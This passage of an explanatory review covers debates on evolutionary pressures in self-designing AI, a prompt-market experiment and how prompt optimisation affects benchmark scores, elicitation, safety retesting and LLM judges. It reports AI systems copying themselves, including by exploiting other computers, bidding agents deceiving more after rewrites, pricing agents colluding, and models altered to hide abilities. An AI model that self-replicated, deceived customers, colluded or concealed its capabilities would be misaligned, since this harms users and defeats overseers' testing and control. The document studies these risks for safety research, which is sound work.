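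People can also control which systems reproduce without controlling what the offspring are like. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AI systems that design their successors. In the model, people control fitness, but the systems determine how likely each possible successor is. A language model played a similar role in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment by rewriting the prompts, and the neutral control suggests that rewriting alone can change behaviour.

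Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave in one case, where AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for resources over many generations. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry treats evolution as a more plausible route to selfish AI than "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives an intelligent system a reason to preserve itself. He calls selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures.

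### The exchange of 2026

Boudry answered *Evolvable AI* in a letter to PNAS called *Domesticated, Not Feral*, and Müller and colleagues replied in July. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but Boudry thinks *Evolvable AI* exaggerates how close it is.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even breeding under human control can go wrong. As systems become more complex, developers can judge them only by their behaviour, which is a poor way to find rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses, for example, a test of 1,000 uses will miss the fault about 90% of the time.

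Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that this is probably true and carries some risk, but that dog breeders also worked for thousands of years without understanding genetics. The comparison is reassuring about traits that a breeder sees often, such as a bad temper, but less so about faults that appear only in unusual situations, the kind Müller and colleagues have in mind.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deceptive systems could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including reproduction with heritable variation. Boudry and Friederich had already argued that a system must have selfish motives before it can hide them from its breeders, so deception can't explain how selfishness evolved. Boudry adds that a language model's false statements aren't deception in the biological sense, because once developers release a model,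 its future copies don't depend on whether anyone believes it.

That needn't be true of a population of prompts, even if it is true of a single released model. If a program kept copying the prompts of the bidders that won the most contracts, it would make more copies of a prompt that led to convincing lies. This is the feedback between success and reproduction that Boudry says is missing. The bidding experiment didn't include it, but Pilgrim and colleagues' market did, though with arithmetic instead of persuasion.

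Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is near, citing two studies in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution. Self-copying would remove the human control over reproduction on which the comparison with domestication depends, although copying alone isn't evolution. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

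The rest of the disagreement is about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and would plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that the principle ignores the benefits people lose by avoiding a technology, and he blames it for air pollution deaths in countries that rejected nuclear power. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may need a special rule.

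### What the market experiment adds

Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment is a breeder scenario, because the researchers set the payment rules and their program did all the copying. It can't show what would happen if agents reproduced on their own, but it supports Müller and colleagues' claim that breeding can go wrong under human control. Boudry and Friederich also accept that claim.

The experiment also weakens one part of the argument from domestication. Boudry and Friederich doubt that selfish systems would have an advantage as long as the criteria people select for are opposed to selfishness or unrelated to it. But accuracy collapsed under a charge for tokens, even though the charge did not mention accuracy. This shows that a criterion may select for or against a trait it leaves out. If seeking power or deceiving customers went with high profits, selection for profit could increase these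 traits too, though the experiment provides no evidence that they do go together.

Pilgrim and colleagues compare their cheap, inaccurate agents to Hendrycks's selfish ones, while stressing that no agent pursued its own interest. The comparison is loose. Describing these prompts as exploiting customers to get themselves copied would resemble a story that Boudry and Friederich mock, in which cocker spaniels' genes "manipulate" breeders by producing floppy ears. The ordinary explanation is enough for the prompts too, since the market paid for wrong answers and charged agents for working.

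Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao (2026) state a related position in the title of their paper, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. Pilgrim and colleagues list them among those who warn that AI systems may evolve in uncontrolled ways, so Ramsey and Tao share the concern but reject selfishness as the reason for it. The token market is consistent with this position, because it produced agents that would harm anyone who relied on their answers, and a search for signs of ambition or self-preservation would have missed the problem.

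The simulation is too simple to show how often this would happen in practice. Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted the mutation instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot, and used one model and one kind of problem. The agents never traded or communicated. Most importantly, the customers in the token market paid for every answer without checking any. Real customers would probably abandon a service that is wrong 90% of the time, and Pilgrim and colleagues expect poor performers to do worse wherever someone verifies the work. But they point out that most real systems limit or charge for tokens, and that in some fields people can't or don't check the answers.

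Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose recognising such situations by assessing each deployment for five properties: whether it can create new agents by itself, whether prompts or memories persist from one agent to the next, whether something varies them, whether something selects among them, and whether the agents have access to outside systems. Market performance counts as selection. Pilgrim and colleagues' market clearly has inheritance, variation and selection, but its agents can't copy themselves and can only submit a number.

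Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to record which earlier prompts each system prompt descends from. Pilgrim and colleagues kept such records, so they know that one founder's descendants usually took over the token market. They could not have learned from the records alone that those descendants had stopped getting the answers right.

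## What does prompt optimisation change about testing models?

A benchmark score measures a model's performance with a particular prompt and test set-up. If a model gets 60% of the questions right, we know that it can answer about that many, apart from lucky guesses and answers it memorised in training, but we don't know how many it could answer with a better prompt. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's ability means little unless it states how the researchers prompted and equipped the model.

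Before automated prompt search became common, researchers already knew that small changes to a prompt could alter a model's test score. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, cites a 2023 study in which small formatting changes altered the accuracy of widely used open models by up to 76 percentage points. It also cites an Anthropic post reporting that relabelling the options in a multiple-choice test from (A) to (1) can change accuracy by about five points. The 76-point figure is an extreme case from outdated models, but a five-point change is enough to reorder models with similar scores.

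### What is elicitation?

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out what a model can do, such as by improving its prompt, giving it tools or training it further. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, for example, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical value. The model scored 21.0% with the usual short prompt and 35.3% with a prompt that had it reason step by step before answering.

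Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 30% on a test of a dangerous skill. A model with these two scores would need the safeguards only if it were tested with the second prompt. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

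Even a thorough prompt search can miss an ability. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, 2025) tested models that researchers had deliberately altered to hide what they could do. Prompting brought out the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning did. Ordinary models may not hide abilities this way, but when a prompt search fails to find an ability, the evidence that the model lacks it is still weaker than if fine-tuning had failed too.

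### How far do benchmark scores move?

Aali and colleagues reran seven benchmarks from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public framework that normally gives every model the same prompt. They compared HELM's short prompt with a step-by-step prompt and two DSPy optimisers. One optimiser searches at random for a good set of worked examples, and the other is MIPROv2, which also rewrites the instruction. The optimisers used only training questions. These are the average scores over the seven benchmarks:

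| Model | HELM's prompt | Step by step | Random search | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.3% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 60.4% |

With the best prompt for each model, scores rose by about six points on average. Almost all of this gain came from step-by-step reasoning rather than from the optimisers. The optimised prompts added about 1,800 tokens to each question, compared with 164 for the step-by-step prompt. The model that gained least was o3 Mini, which already reasons before it answers. Most leading models now do the same, so repeating the experiment today would probably produce smaller gains.

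Aali and colleagues report that the models' ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Some of these changes are too small to mean much. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, o3 Mini led Claude by 0.8 points with HELM's prompt and trailed it by 2.2 points when each had its best prompt, but each score has a margin of error of about three points. The change on GSM8K is more convincing, because GPT-4o went from 2.9 points behind Gemini to 6.5 points ahead.

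The models' averages are in the same order in every column of the table, but the gaps between them change. Qwen3 4B, a small open model, was 23 points behind o3 Mini with HELM's prompt and about 13 points behind with the optimised ones. On MMLU-Pro, it trailed the much larger Llama model by 20 points with HELM's prompt but matched it when each had its best prompt. Someone choosing a cheap model based on HELM's scores would have badly underrated Qwen3 4B.

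Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, found much larger changes in rank. They ran a separate prompt search for each of five models from 2024, whose names they withheld. They used TextGrad, which revises instructions in response to written criticism, on eight datasets, and a version of MIPRO on three. To compare the rankings before and after, they used Kendall's τ, which in its simplest form is

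τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of models that stay in the same order and D is the number that swap. It is 1 if the ranking doesn't change, −1 if it reverses and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The average was 0.23 with TextGrad and 0.36 with MIPRO. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.23 means that only about 62% of the pairs kept their order.

This may exaggerate the effect of the prompts. Five models make only ten pairs, so τ falls to 0.4 if just three pairs swap order. If the models have similar scores, chance alone can produce that many swaps. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each search once, so they can't tell how similar the results of a second search would have been. They also left out reasoning models.

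*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, shows that changing the prompt can shift a model's rank a lot while barely changing its score. It tested 15 models with three prompts, from generic to specific. Some models moved by up to seven places in the overall ranking, but the typical model's score varied by only 0.034 between prompts, about 14% of the gap between the best and worst models. The large moves happened in the middle of the ranking, where a score difference of 0.01 or 0.02 amounts to several places. The strongest and weakest groups stayed apart with all three prompts.

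Prompt optimisation can also change how newer models rank. In the chess experiment by Lesort and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started more than five points behind GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2. After the search, it was about two points ahead of Luna, which no optimiser had improved, and one point ahead of Muse Spark. The one-point lead could easily be chance, but Flash Lite had at least caught up. Before optimisation, it cost about a tenth as much to run as either of the other models.

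### Is it fair to give every model the same prompt?

Using one prompt for all models takes little work and is easy to repeat. According to Aali and colleagues, HELM's developers also wanted to encourage models that work without "model-specific incantations", so they chose simple prompts. If ordinary users write simple prompts, such a test also measures how well the models will work for them.

Testing every model with the same prompt can favour some of them. Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting site Metaculus, optimised prompts for predicting future events. The best ones for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also worked well on two other OpenAI models, but not on Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek-R1. He calls this pattern tentative. If it is common, a tester who develops a prompt on one company's model and then uses it to test every model gives that company an advantage, perhaps without noticing.

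Running a separate search for each model removes this advantage, but the result then depends on the search as well as the model. In Aali and colleagues' results on MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 75.3% and GPT-4o scored 68.7% when MIPROv2 optimised a prompt for each model. When GEPA was used instead, GPT-4o came out ahead, with 73.2% to Gemini's 69.5%. The language model that writes the prompts may also matter. Sadjoli and colleagues used GPT-4o and Lesort and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash, and either might write prompts that suit models from the same family.

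An obvious remedy is to give each search the same budget, measured in either money or calls. In the chess experiment, 1,000 calls with the starting prompt cost $0.17 for Flash Lite and $1.92 for Luna, which writes much longer outputs. The same amount of money would therefore pay for about 11 times as many calls to Flash Lite as to Luna. A company with a fixed budget would care about the money, while a researcher comparing the models' abilities might prefer to equalise the calls.

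Held-out questions remove the selection noise from each search, as long as the tester chooses between optimisers without looking at the test scores. Lesort and colleagues reported each model's best optimiser by its test score, which slightly favours models whose results vary a lot. Testers also can't tell from held-out questions whether another search would have found a better prompt for one of the models. Repeating each search, with different optimisers if possible, would give them some idea.

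Aali and colleagues recommend that public leaderboards report scores under several prompts. Their own results on MMLU-Pro show how this helps. These are the lowest and highest scores over all six kinds of prompt they tried, including GEPA's:

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.1% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.7% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 41.7% | 68.6% |

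Claude's lowest score is higher than the other three models' highest scores, so its lead doesn't depend on which of these prompts is used. The ranges for Gemini and GPT-4o overlap, so their ranking depends on the prompt. A weakness of ranges is that they can widen but never narrow as testers try more prompts. Aali and colleagues warn that developers may optimise prompts to climb a leaderboard, and they want leaderboards to report how much searching went into each score.

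The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects the public bodies that test AI in ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly advises testers always to score every model's answers in the same way, but to choose prompts to suit the purpose of the test. For a company that will optimise its prompt anyway, the relevant score is the one a model reaches after a prompt search the company could afford. A test of what a model could do if misused should look for the highest score a capable user could reach, even if that means a different prompt for each model.

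### Elicitation in tests of dangerous capabilities

In a dangerous-capability test, poor prompting makes a model look safer than it is. The AI Security Institute therefore does elicitation research in all its main areas of risk, including cyber attacks and criminal misuse. Its techniques include prompts that encourage a model to plan, tools such as a command line, picking the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise each other. The institute does not list automated prompt search among these techniques, although it asks its researchers to try every prompting technique that might help.

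The institute also uses elicitation to represent different kinds of attacker. A beginner may type a simple request, while an expert group can make many attempts and use a complex scaffold. Tools such as GEPA blur this distinction, because their code is public and using them takes little skill in writing prompts. Aali and colleagues' most expensive optimisation run cost less than $10. An attacker would still need a set of tasks and a way to score them. This may be the harder part for something like a weapon, where nobody can test thousands of attempts cheaply.

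At least one AI company mentions prompt optimisation in its safety policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, quotes one that lists prompt optimisation, fine-tuning, tools and teams of agents among the ways to bring out a model's full abilities. In the same policy, the company promises to match the resources of the people who might misuse the model. The graders gave the policy 75% on this point and asked for more detail about those resources. The policy doesn't show that the company ran an automated search in any particular test, or how large any search was.

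Better elicitation also risks overstating what a model can do, if testers keep changing the prompt until it suits the test questions. To prevent this, METR (2024), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, proposed that testers improve the agent on a separate set of development tasks, finding and fixing the most important causes of failure. During the real test, they may still correct spurious failures, which don't reflect a real limit on the agent, but no others. An automated search fits this scheme well, as long as it has access only to the development tasks. The International Network also asks testers who revise a prompt repeatedly to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Most optimisers could save the changes and scores automatically.

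### Why does a revised agent need a new safety test?

A safety test measures how an agent behaves with its current prompt. If an optimiser later rewrites that prompt, the agent may behave differently even though its weights haven't changed. The bidding agents deceived more often after a single rewrite, and the pricing agents charged very different prices under two prompts that never mentioned collusion. Certifying either agent with its first prompt would have given little evidence of how it would behave with the second.

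Testers can manage this problem more easily for abilities than for behaviour. If they have searched hard for the prompt that gets the most out of a model, later prompts will probably not do much better, and testers can allow for some improvement. A second report from METR (2024) describes such a safety margin, which covers dangerous abilities that further work might bring out before the next round of tests, or that outsiders might bring out if they stole the weights. Behaviour has no comparable upper limit to search for. A new prompt can make an agent more or less honest, or more or less careful, so a good result with one prompt doesn't guarantee a good result with another.

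Retesting would mean running the revised agent, with its real tools and scaffold, through the same safety scenarios as the old one. This can take many runs, because serious failures are usually rare. After 300 runs without a failure, testers could conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. To reliably detect a rise from 2% to 4%, they would need about 1,100 runs with each prompt.

An optimiser that accepts dozens of revisions can't repeat a test of that size for each one. It could instead run a short safety check on every candidate and save the full test for the prompt people intend to use. The full test needs scenarios the search has never used. Once a search has rejected prompts for failing particular scenarios, passing those scenarios is no longer good evidence, for the same reason that a validation score can't replace a held-out test.

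The scenarios should also cover behaviour that the search didn't reward. Pilgrim and colleagues' token market would have passed any test that measured only cost. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) recommends testing knowledge of weapons and cyber attacks in more than one question format and inside scaffolds, because a multiple-choice test of the bare model may give a wrong estimate of the risk. This advice applies to the first test as much as to later ones, but each change to an agent is another chance for the test to stop matching real use.

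Some agents revise their own prompts or skill files during use. A test before release covers only the starting version of such an agent, so later versions need an automatic check before they take effect. Developers could also limit which parts of the prompt can change, though changes to those parts can still circumvent the fixed ones. The International Network's guidance doesn't settle these questions, since it leaves tests of agents, and tests of how a model tends to behave, to other documents.

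The same kind of search can also look for inputs on which a model fails.

### Can prompt search improve the judge?

Many tests use a language model as a judge to mark the answers. An optimiser can rewrite the judge's prompt so that its marks agree better with human ones. *A Comparative Study of DSPy Teleprompter Algorithms* (2024) did this for a GPT-4o judge that looked for made-up claims. Before optimisation, the judge agreed with the labels in 82% of cases when it reasoned step by step. MIPROv2 was among the optimisers that improved it.

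Agreement can look high by accident if most answers deserve the same mark, so researchers often use Cohen's κ:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the share of answers on which the judge and the human labels agree, and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 85% by chance, κ is 0.05/0.15, or about 0.33.

Lu and colleagues used SPEAR to tune judges for a LinkedIn assistant that helps recruiters describe the people they want to hire. One judge checks whether the assistant has recorded the job's location correctly. With its original prompt, this judge agreed with human annotators hardly more than chance would predict (κ = 0.035). Over seven separate searches, SPEAR raised κ to 0.483 on average, while GEPA reached 0.260 and TextGrad 0.159. The annotators agreed with one another at κ = 0.74.

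Lu and colleagues traced one high-scoring run (0.76) to show how SPEAR works on this judge. SPEAR's code showed that many of the judge's mistakes involved phrases such as "within commutable distance". The assistant had produced some geographically meaningless requirements, such as commuting distance to "US/EMEA", and human labellers had passed them. SPEAR rewrote the rules to accept only locations the recruiter had stated and to fail impossible commutes. An optimiser can therefore expose contradictions between the labels and the marking rules, which people should settle before they rely on the judge.

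The κ of 0.483 comes from the 130 examples that SPEAR used to choose its prompts, so it probably overstates the improvement. Lu and colleagues also split those examples in half, searching on one half and testing on the other. SPEAR had the best test result for two of three judges. For the third, which checks the type of employment, SPEAR's κ fell from 0.820 on the search half to 0.377 on the test half, where GEPA's judge reached 0.691. With about 65 examples in each half, these figures are very uncertain, but the fall is large enough to suggest overfitting.

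Tuning the judge also makes it harder to compare models over time. If testers revise the judge between two models, a difference in scores may come from the marking. They can avoid this by saving the old model's answers and having the new judge mark them again. They also need to check each revised judge against a fresh sample of human marks, particularly if another optimiser is using the judge's scores and may have learned to exploit its remaining faults.
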